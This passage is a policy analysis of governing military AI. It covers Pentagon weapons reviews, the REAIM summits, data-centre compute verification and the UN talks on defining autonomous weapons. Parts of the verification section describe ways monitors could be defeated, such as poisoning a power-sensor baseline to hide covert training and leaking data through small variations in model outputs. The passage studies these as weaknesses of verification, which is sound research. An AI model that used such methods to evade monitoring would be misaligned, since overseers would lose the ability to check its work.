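4. Before the drone enters service, three senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check the test results, the operators' training, the arrangements for monitoring and the final legal review. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.
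5. After that, engineers test further changes to make sure that safety features still work. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved, both senior reviews start over.

This is a serious procedure, and its fifth step deals directly with software updates, which few treaty proposals do. However, it contains no numerical pass mark, and whether a weapon gets senior review can depend on the word "intended" in the first step. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous one by what the military intends it to do. The drone fits both definitions if the army says it intends to leave the setting off. It would then skip the senior review, although commanders would need approval before switching the setting on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack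 of agreement over what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires notice of every waiver, and notice within 30 days of any change to the directive. It also requires an annual report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public learns much less. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that when campaigners asked in January 2023 how the Pentagon had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. A foreign government deciding whether to trust American restraint can therefore read an excellent checklist but has almost no information about which weapons have passed it.

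A directive is also easy to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review into law. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop these weapons, and that the military keep records of targeting data and a register of failures and near misses. Liang was unsure the bill would pass, and pointed out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for operational testing by two-thirds.

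### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 the United States tried to spread these practices abroad. It presented a draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy that February and issued the final version in November. The declaration resembles the directive in outline. Endorsing states say that they will:

- carry out legal reviews and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
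- train the people who use military AI, and reduce unintended bias;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it for that purpose throughout its life;
- document their methods so that their own personnel can audit them;
- build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

The February draft also included a request that states keep people in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the final version did not.

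By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The official list still had that date in the summer of 2026, and Trump's memorandum does not mention the declaration. His administration does not seem to have withdrawn from it, but there is little sign that it is recruiting more states.

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have also lost support. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, without Russia, and around 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, produced a list of principles on human responsibility, testing and sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed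 it at the close, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine but not the United States or China. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

A voluntary text is supposed to attract states that would refuse a treaty. This worked at the summit in The Hague but had stopped working by the summit in A Coruña.

### Hotlines, markings and shared testing practice

Confidence-building measures are less demanding than a declaration of principles. They are meant to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, and rivals can adopt them while disagreeing on other issues. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and safe distances without reducing their fleets.

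Suppose a drone loses its link during a patrol, crosses a border and heads for a foreign convoy. Its owner could use an incident hotline to tell the other side that nobody ordered an attack and to give the drone's position and remaining flight time. The other side could then shoot it down and treat the matter as an accident. The communication channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 might eventually serve this purpose. But a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. A hotline works better if the caller can add something an attacker would be reluctant to reveal, such as a course that allows the other side to destroy the drone.

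Marking autonomous vessels is simpler. An uncrewed boat could show a light or broadcast a radio code when it is operating autonomously, so that a foreign captain knows a shouted warning may have no effect. Navies might accept this in peacetime, when collisions are the main worry, but they would switch the signal off in wartime because it would help an enemy find the boat and work out how to fool it.

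States can also show each other how they test weapons without revealing how a given weapon scored. An army could explain which kinds of jamming it simulates, or how much it retests after a software update. Even a rival has some reason to help, since a badly tested drone on one side of a border is dangerous to both. The exchange would have to begin with vocabulary, because the terms differ among allies too. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", the United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO has a third phrase.

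### Each state as its own judge

The obvious criticism of all these tools is that each state judges itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with being serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns. A state that reviews its own weapons can be lenient, and outsiders cannot tell a lenient review from a strict one.

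In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. The survey covered six principles for "responsible AI" that the department had adopted in 2021. Most officials had taken at least first steps to follow them, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, adds that the office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

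Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, these voluntary standards come from the country that has done most to write such standards down, and its own staff report gaps. The survey also slightly supports the case for national oversight, because an independent body conducted it and published the results. Few people expect a similar public audit of Russian or Chinese projects, and American officials complain about this asymmetry.

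Defenders reply that shared practice is what states can achieve now. Cleobury compares declarations on AI with nuclear powers' moratoria on testing. Other states can hardly verify such promises, and a government can revoke them overnight, but they are quick to make and useful as a first step. To strengthen them, Cleobury proposes that the five permanent members of the Security Council each promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and that a Council resolution then endorse the promises. The proposal looked optimistic in 2023 and looks more so now, since four of the five voted against a General Assembly resolution on human control of the same systems in 2025.

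The reply also assumes that the major powers want to share their practice. In 2025 the United States voted against even informal exchanges on military AI, but it has since asked for voluntary ones in the expert group. It could start by telling the other delegations how many weapons have gone through its senior review and how many failed.

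## The case for rules on data centres instead of weapons

A foreign government cannot observe an American weapons review, and under a ban it could not check the drone's setting either. Some researchers therefore conclude that states should write rules for things outsiders can find and count, above all the chips in large data centres. This position comes mainly from research institutes, and most of its supporters worry more about the most powerful models than about drones.

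Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. Each kind got two ratings, one for an agreement that states put into effect immediately and one for an agreement that follows five years of serious effort. Four of the ratings bear on arms control:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
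|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Rules on weapons rate slightly higher in the "today" column, with "very limited" against "no" for data centres. The case for data centres therefore rests on a forecast about engineering, and the ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. The ratings make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, with wider coverage taking one to three years. So far, small research teams have done most of the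 work, and the effort has been much smaller than the forecast assumes.

The weapons rating improves so little because armies would still guard their designs and could change the software after inspectors left. A data centre stays in one place, and inspectors can leave instruments in it.

### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The parties to a treaty could track each chip from the factory to a registered building and, in the worst case, halt production.

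The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the 4.5 million untraced chips are somewhere in China. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. That amount keeps shrinking because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation.

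### Thresholds as a stand-in for safety

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need a rule to apply. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which caps the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one model. Inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. If the owner can account for nearly all of those hours, the rest are too few for a forbidden training run.

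Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain why they chose such a rule in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Ideally, they write, states would approve each powerful model on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. But they found this hard to discuss while the understanding of AI safety was so underdeveloped, "so we use the proxy of pre-training compute thresholds".

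Rules on data centres are attractive because engineers can sometimes build them into the equipment. One of the more promising ideas in their report is to wire chips together in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The group can still serve users, because text answers contain little data. But training a large model across many groups would be impractical, because the chips would have to exchange huge volumes of numbers over the slow links. Inspectors can check this limit by examining the cables, without reading any code.

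But a limit on training does not restrict how anyone uses the finished model. An army could train a model below the cap and use it to draw up lists of targets, while a hospital that needed a larger model would be in breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, makes the general point that a state may prove it stayed below a set number of operations without this addressing the danger people were worried about. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya expects that neither total training compute nor the split between training and inference will be enough to catch covert violations, and wants the verifier to be able to identify every individual workload.

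### How a verifier could check uses

The same buildings that train models also answer queries, so a verifier could in principle check uses there as well. Suppose a treaty said that no party shall use a model in a data centre to choose targets for attack, and that a defence ministry ran a large model in one. Put together from the Oxford and MIRI designs, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The ministry declares a plan for its inference. The plan identifies the model and the chips, lists the kinds of request the model may answer, and can set different rules for different groups of users.
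2. As the model runs, devices on the building's cables compute a cryptographic hash of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its content. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the ministry keeps the full records.
3. The verifier then picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The ministry takes the matching records to a neutral facility, where neither side should be able to steal the other's secrets. Software there confirms that each record fits its hash, runs the query again to see whether the declared model really gives that answer, and tests the request against the plan. The verifier learns only the result.

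The order of the second and third steps matters most. If the ministry knew in advance which records the verifier would open, it could keep those accurate and falsify the rest. Once the verifier holds the hashes, a record that was later rewritten would no longer match its hash.

Engineers have tested parts of this procedure. The fourth step long looked doubtful because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. Repeating a query therefore often gives a slightly different result, and a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran standard software on several kinds of Nvidia chip and got results identical to the last bit, provided that the hardware, the software versions and the number of queries processed together were the same. The exceptions came from a few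 routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Without those routines, a cheat could not use rounding as an excuse. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same hardware.

The second step is still mostly a design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the device that would sit on the cables, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. They also calculated how much data a cheat could get past it by hiding the data in small variations in a model's answers. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the work exactly should prevent most of this leakage, if the operator has to record the conditions needed to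 reproduce it. Amodo, a hardware company, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that re-runs recorded work.

The procedure also fails if the ministry can do other work on the same chips and keep it out of the records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one defence by clamping a sensor to the power supply of a single chip. Software learned the pattern of electric current during permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It detected training hidden among ordinary queries in all 188 test episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier studies in 2026 instead taught software to recognise training from examples. Their accuracy was 97% and 98%, but one method caught only 43% of a disguised kind of training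 that was not among its examples.

This is a better result than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. But Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the sensor by running a little training while the verifier was recording what permitted work looks like. The monitor could then miss covert training without any sign of a fault. Adding 18 contaminated five-second samples to 340 clean ones was enough to hide one form of covert training completely. Although a sensor of this kind can distinguish training from inference, it cannot show whether the inference is for targeting or weather forecasting.

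Simpler verification tools are closer to practical use outside arms control. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a research meeting, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods, and reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. In an April 2026 article for Lawfare, Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data without showing each other the data. Harack thinks such tools are good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against the United States or China.

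### How many checks are enough

The verifier cannot re-run everything, so the scheme depends on sampling. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the sealed records break the rules. If the verifier opens one record at random, the chance of missing a violation is 1 − *f*. With *n* independent draws, the chance of missing every time is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

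1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one query in 1,000 is forbidden, 3,000 checks have a 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for falsified records and get 96% from 3,200 checks. The formula does not depend on the total number of queries, so 3,000 checks work as well on a billion queries as on a million if the forbidden share is the same.

For small values of *f*, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*f* checks, or about 3 million for a use that makes up one query in a million. That would be 0.3% of a day's traffic in a data centre that answered a billion queries a day, and Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of items daily. A verifier that could run only 3,000 checks a day would have a 0.3% chance of catching the same use on any given day, but about a two-thirds chance over a year if the cheating continued.

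The formula also implies that an operator who needs 1,000 forbidden answers can hide them better by serving more lawful customers, because that lowers *f*. In the extreme case, there is only one forbidden query. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training work, gives the exact formula for the chance of detection when the verifier never opens the same record twice. If only one record is bad, that chance equals the share of records opened, so a verifier who wants a 95% chance of finding the query must open 95% of the records.

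All of this assumes that the verifier will recognise a violation when it opens the record. That is reasonable for a falsified record, because the re-run either matches it or does not. But deciding whether an honestly recorded query was *forbidden* takes judgement, and software that does this will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one lawful query in 10,000, 3 million checks would produce about 300 false alarms alongside the three or so real violations. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and that it would deter less if a cheat could blame every alarm on a fault. The proposed remedy is an agreed step-by-step procedure for investigating alarms, but Cankaya asks readers what that procedure should be.

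### The same query from a different person

Harack and colleagues think data-centre rules can work, but they also give the best reason to doubt that such rules can govern how AI is used. A security tester hired by a bank and a criminal who wants to rob it can ask the same model the same question about the same software and get the same answer. Only the context makes one use lawful and the other a violation.

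Military uses have the same problem. The question "Which vehicles in this picture are armoured?" could come from a relief agency planning a safe route or from officers planning an air strike. The sealed record would prove that someone put the question to the declared model at a certain time, but not why. Cankaya calls running an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to defend against.

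The reply is to add identity checks to the plan. Users would log in, each group would have its own permissions, and the verifier would check that only licensed testers had asked for ways to break into software. This works well against private criminals, whom a government also wants to stop, but badly when the government is the suspect, because the government issues the logins. A defence ministry could register its targeting staff as a mapping agency, and the verifier would then have to investigate the agency, which is a very different task from counting chips.

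The United States already has a rule that depends on who the user is. Since November 2026 it has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule also covers firms with Chinese parent companies, and it treats a data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. Data centres that serve companies from Russia, Iran or Cuba must also identify their users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

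The limit of 760 chips is far below what satellites can reliably find. Washington can attempt it because it can refuse to sell chips to anyone who will not cooperate, which a verifier under a treaty between equals could not do. Enforcing the rule also requires knowing only who rents the machines and how many, which is much easier to establish than what the renters ask the model to do. Even so, ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

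Harack's Lawfare article suggests a cruder rule for arms control, under which a state would show that its civilian data centres do no military work. The verifier would not need to sort acceptable military queries from unacceptable ones, but would still have to know which customers were civilian, and an ordinary contractor could pass the AI's answers on to an army. However, large and constant military traffic would be harder to disguise than a few queries.

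### When one query is too many

Harack and colleagues accept that a small amount of use may be enough to cause great harm, such as by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Sampling is a poor defence against this because it can easily miss a single record. They suggest that the data centre could instead test every request automatically before releasing the answer. This would slow the service somewhat and put the tests on the inspected state's own machines, where its engineers could study them and learn which wording passes.

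Cankaya's answer relies on deterrence. A state has to evade the verifier every time to keep its cheating secret. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain.

That is a reasonable answer for targeting, which an army would do thousands of times in a campaign. It is much weaker for a single query that yields the design of a weapon, and weaker still for a government that has already decided on war and no longer cares whether others find out. Harack and colleagues also expect that armies might agree to checks only after a delay, perhaps a long one, so that the records no longer reveal current operations. Nitze's test requires that the verifier be able to respond in time, and after such a delay it may be too late.

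### Models that never enter a data centre

None of these measures would apply to the hypothetical drone. Its recognition model runs on a chip inside the airframe, so no query passes through a monitored cable. Training such a small model takes far less equipment than the schemes are meant to watch. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of chips running for several months, and deliberately exclude smaller activity so that verification does not intrude on everyone who uses a computer. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming chips and ordinary processors. Even a model trained in a monitored building could be copied onto a memory stick and used elsewhere, where rules about that building would not apply.

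Supporters can reply that armies also use large models to sift intelligence, plan operations and propose targets, and that these models do need data centres. The rules Baker and colleagues have in mind include limits on military uses. Harack and colleagues suggest, as an idea for further study, housing military chips in containers that an army could move to secret locations, so that it could prove compliance without telling the verifier where its computers are. If this worked, states could regulate an important part of military AI, though the part furthest from the weapons discussed in the Geneva talks.

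Even there, the records would cover only part of the rule that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the rule is that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A sealed record could prove that a model recommended an attack at 4:10 a.m., but not that the general who approved it a minute later had read the recommendation.

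## Can the key terms be defined?

A sealed record cannot settle whether that general exercised human judgement, because governments do not agree on what the phrase requires. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on that question and on the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, opens with a warning that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. The final report, listed by the UN's disarmament office as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), came nine months and three drafts later.

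### From the December draft to the September elements

Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, explained many of the changes to delegates as he made them, and Human Rights Watch listed the main cuts afterwards. In the table, IHL stands for international humanitarian law, or the law of war.

| Matter | Draft of December 2025 | Elements of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks | A weapon that "is capable of" this, unless people determine the specific target or group of targets |
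| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Making and selling | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they cannot use lawfully | No such paragraph |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No reference to design or development |
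| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | No reference | No reference, though the words stood in the drafts from June to early September |

In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and selling weapons, and left the matter to future negotiations, because of a disagreement over whether to use "shall" or "should". On 3 September he told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have (United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript). Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal.

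Four terms describing the machine itself were added to the draft and removed within three months. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an essay by the law professor Aurel Sari, cites the June draft, which required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. For the hypothetical drone, this would mean roughly that its owners know beforehand how it will behave, it behaves that way consistently, engineers can reconstruct what it did, and somebody can explain why it chose one lorry over another. Delegates at the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) on 2 September were still debating qualifiers such as "adequately". In den Bosch kept the requirement the next morning and added some clarification, although he knew that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed legal terms. The requirement had been removed from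 the draft by the following night.

In a summary a week later, also transcribed by the United Nations, In den Bosch said the remaining text required that people *can* understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The December draft had asked states to ensure that people actually understood them. He had softened this because understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could presumably meet the softer requirement by issuing a clear manual, even if a drone operator never read it.

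Human Rights Watch says the change narrows the applicable law to the law of war alone, which may be slightly too pessimistic. When the United States proposed similar wording in the last week, Norway took it to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. Neither reading covers a police force that buys the same drone in peacetime, one of the ICRC's worries about weapons that target people.

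Under the December draft, states were to restrict these weapons to "military objects", but the July draft dropped this limit before the September session began. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticizes the change and asks for a restriction to objects that are military by nature. It gives the example of an army that borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers and returns it before the strike. A weapon set to hit that kind of bus would then kill civilians, whereas a tank is very unlikely to be put to civilian use.

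### What "is capable of" covers

A few hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read his understanding of the definition into the record of a formal session. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The definition does not depend on what a weapon was designed for or on its main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

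The statement may matter later, because the definition leaves room for future changes and somebody could propose a purpose test again. Armies have good reason to like such a test, because the evidence of a weapon's purpose is mostly in its specifications and manuals, which the army that owns the weapon writes or pays for.

Suppose the drone's specification calls it a remote-controlled weapon and describes the setting as an emergency backup. Whether the drone is an autonomous weapon then depends on the definition:

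| Situation | By capability | By design purpose | By actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage, setting off | Yes | No | No |
| On a mission, setting off, operator approves the strike | Yes | No | No |
| On a mission, setting on, link holds, operator approves the strike | Yes | No | No |
| On a mission, setting on, link fails, drone strikes alone | Yes | No | Yes |

Defining autonomous weapons by their design purpose gives the strangest result, because a drone that chose and destroyed a lorry by itself would not count as one if it wasn't designed to do so. Defining them by actual use classifies that drone correctly, but only after the attack, so inspectors have nothing to look for beforehand.

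A definition based on capability covers a drone even while its autonomous mode is switched off. The elements do not restrict ownership, however, so an army can stockpile these drones and still comply. The text no longer includes the paragraph on making and stockpiling, which covered only weapons that a state could not use lawfully. The definition mainly determines which weapons need the legal reviews, training and limits on use that the rest of the text describes.

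The capability test also has an exception that is hard to reconcile with it. Since March 2026 the drafts have excluded a weapon when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine its specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group" means one those people have picked out, such as a particular formation. "Those six tanks on the ridge" would qualify, but "any tank in the valley" would not, because the weapon would still be choosing among tanks. This works well for missiles. But when the drone's setting is off, it attacks only what an operator has approved, so the exception seems to exclude it, while the chair's statement about capability seems to include it. He told delegates to read the sentences together, which will not help much if they conflict.

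It is also unclear when a weapon must be capable of operating autonomously to meet the definition. A drone without an autonomous mode could get one from a memory stick in an afternoon. If the ability to add the software counts, many drones with a camera and a decent chip are already autonomous weapons. If the software must be installed, a state can keep its drones outside the definition by storing the software on a server until it needs it.

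### Two verbs or three

The group debated at length whether to list "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* calls the choice of functions one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. If the verbs are joined by "and", a weapon must perform every listed function on its own to meet the definition, so a longer list covers fewer weapons.

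Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces how the group's wording changed. In 2019 the group wrote of autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. In November 2024 the wording was "identify and/or select, and engage". The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, because, he reasoned, selecting a target includes identifying it, but he restored it in December. At one session in 2025, delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 text in support, although that text uses "or".

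Sari thinks the argument was partly misconceived, because machines never do all the identifying or all the selecting. People decide that the drone should look for troop carriers, build the profile it compares with its camera image, and set how close a match must be. The drone then checks whether a vehicle fits. Sari would drop "identify" again and keep the exception for specific targets, since that exception depends on who chose the object the weapon hits. That seems right, and it would also stop an army from escaping the definition by giving a person a nominal part in identifying targets.

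### Guns, mines, munitions and advice

The American Phalanx gun has protected ships from incoming missiles since 1980. It searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit without an operator's input, so by capability it is an autonomous weapon. Britain suggested otherwise in 2018, arguing that such systems *detect* targets according to parameters they are given but do not *select* them by their own reasoning. That distinction is hard to maintain when several objects approach at once and the gun has to pick one. It is simpler to accept that the gun is an autonomous weapon but mostly unobjectionable, because it shoots at missiles in places where civilians are usually absent. The December draft also left room to exclude certain types of system later.

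A mine also kills without anyone's approval, but it reacts to whatever comes near rather than comparing possible targets, and a separate protocol to the convention already regulates it. Most delegations therefore leave mines out. A mine triggered by the sound of a tank's engine but not a car's would be harder to classify, because it would apply a criterion of the kind that Sari says ordinary mines lack. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons covers those triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the mines protocol.

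Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, include some of the clearest cases. An army can launch Israel's Harpy without knowing where any enemy radar is. The munition searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile types, dives on a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. An American HARM missile also homes in on radar, but the crew normally chooses the radar before firing, so the missile falls outside the definition. Sari notes that some homing weapons lock on only after launch. If the crew lets such a weapon attack any target of a given class within a search area, it starts to resemble the Harpy. In March 2026 some delegations feared that the definition would cover existing homing missiles, and a strict capability test could do that.

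Software that only recommends targets is outside the definition, because a person makes the final decision. Wolf's *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* treats that human decision as the difference between the two kinds of system. An August 2024 draft might have covered such software, because it included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the chair had removed those words by November.

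That removal put a large part of current military AI outside the talks. American officials confirmed that AI helped analysts find potential targets in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes Lavender, Israeli software that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, and says operators often spent about twenty seconds on each one. A person formally approved each strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, though it may have had more influence over who died than any Phalanx gun has.

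### What each formula asks of an operator

Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that without it nobody can be meaningfully responsible or accountable. In the drone example, the operator would presumably have to know enough about the lorry and its surroundings to make a real choice, and be able to enforce that choice. Approving every picture within three seconds would not meet this standard, but the phrase doesn't specify how much knowledge and time would be enough. It appears in neither the December draft nor the chair's summary of the final elements, and by September a side event at the talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

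The December draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase most supporters of a treaty could accept. Under the accompanying measures, a commander would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and the weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. The weapon would also need a way for people to deactivate it in time "and/or" a mechanism for destroying or disabling itself. The "and/or" would allow the drone to strike alone after losing its link, provided a timer eventually disabled it. The ICRC's 2021 scheme is stricter because it requires that a person be able to step in.

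The list contains no figures. In the last week, the ICRC told delegates that there is no precise limit on the size of an area or the length of a period (United Nations transcript, 2026). It gave this generality as a reason to make the measures binding.

In the last week the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because it thought the old order suggested somebody must supervise the weapon continuously. Britain agreed with the change and said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean that a machine controls itself. Norway also disliked the reversal, but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs made clear what people had to do.

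Those paragraphs produced a more important dispute over when people must be able to act. The chair suggested that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that an attack will be lawful. Pakistan replied that such a determination could replace control. A commander could conclude in good faith that an attack would be lawful, launch the weapon, and have met the paragraph's requirements in full. Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement while the weapon was operating. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway answered that the Irish wording would require only the ability to apply a new judgement whenever the law requires one, not constant control.

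The chair's suggestion would let a commander who had studied the road and found only military traffic send the drone out with the setting on. The Irish wording would probably forbid the setting on any road where the traffic might change, because nobody could apply a new judgement if a school bus turned onto the road while the enemy was jamming the link.

The United States prefers the phrase in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves each army to decide how much is appropriate. The Lieber Institute's May essay explains that a counter-drone system under heavy attack might need less human input than a loitering munition over a city.

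Pakistan objected to the related American formula, "good faith human judgement and care", on the grounds that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. A commander who prepared diligently would satisfy a duty of care whatever the weapon could do afterwards. The United States could reply that the law of war generally judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known. But that is a rule for deciding whether to punish someone, and states also need one for deciding which weapons to deploy.

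The last formula is the December draft's prohibition on any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC regards this as one of the central prohibitions. Singapore wanted to keep "anticipated" in the paragraphs on human judgement because the law requires foresight, not perfect prediction, and Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated". Israel objected to making control depend on a human determination for each use.

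Sari doubts that a commander can fully meet this standard before launch. According to Sari, the ICRC expects the user to be satisfied, on activating the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. But the duty to verify a target applies to a particular object. A commander can easily establish in advance that rocket launchers are military targets, Sari writes, but this does not show that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". A person or a machine has to check that after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make it itself, or abort the attack whenever civilians or their property might be at risk.

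Sari is right that the check cannot be complete at launch. The ICRC's approach can still help, because its limits on place, time and type of target are meant to make cases like the ice-cream van rare. But the formula leaves open how small the chance of a mistake has to be, and cutting "predictability" and "reliability" made this even less clear.

### Difficult to define, or useful to leave vague?

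Wording may be vague because the subject is hard or because governments want to keep their options open. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, mentions both difficulty in conceptualising the concerns and distrust between states. The researcher also blames a debate that treats a binding treaty as the only question.

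The ICRC's record is good evidence that the definition is hard, because the ICRC has no army or weapons to protect and so had little reason to be evasive. In 2014 it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as separate functions. The next year it folded identification into selection, and in 2025 it proposed making "identify" a separate function again.

Difficulty of definition does not explain what happened to the limits on use. "Number of engagements" is a simple concept, since an army can write "no more than two strikes" into an order. In the last week the chair's suggested text still left the phrase out, on the grounds that "scale of operation" already covered it, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC all asked for it to be restored.

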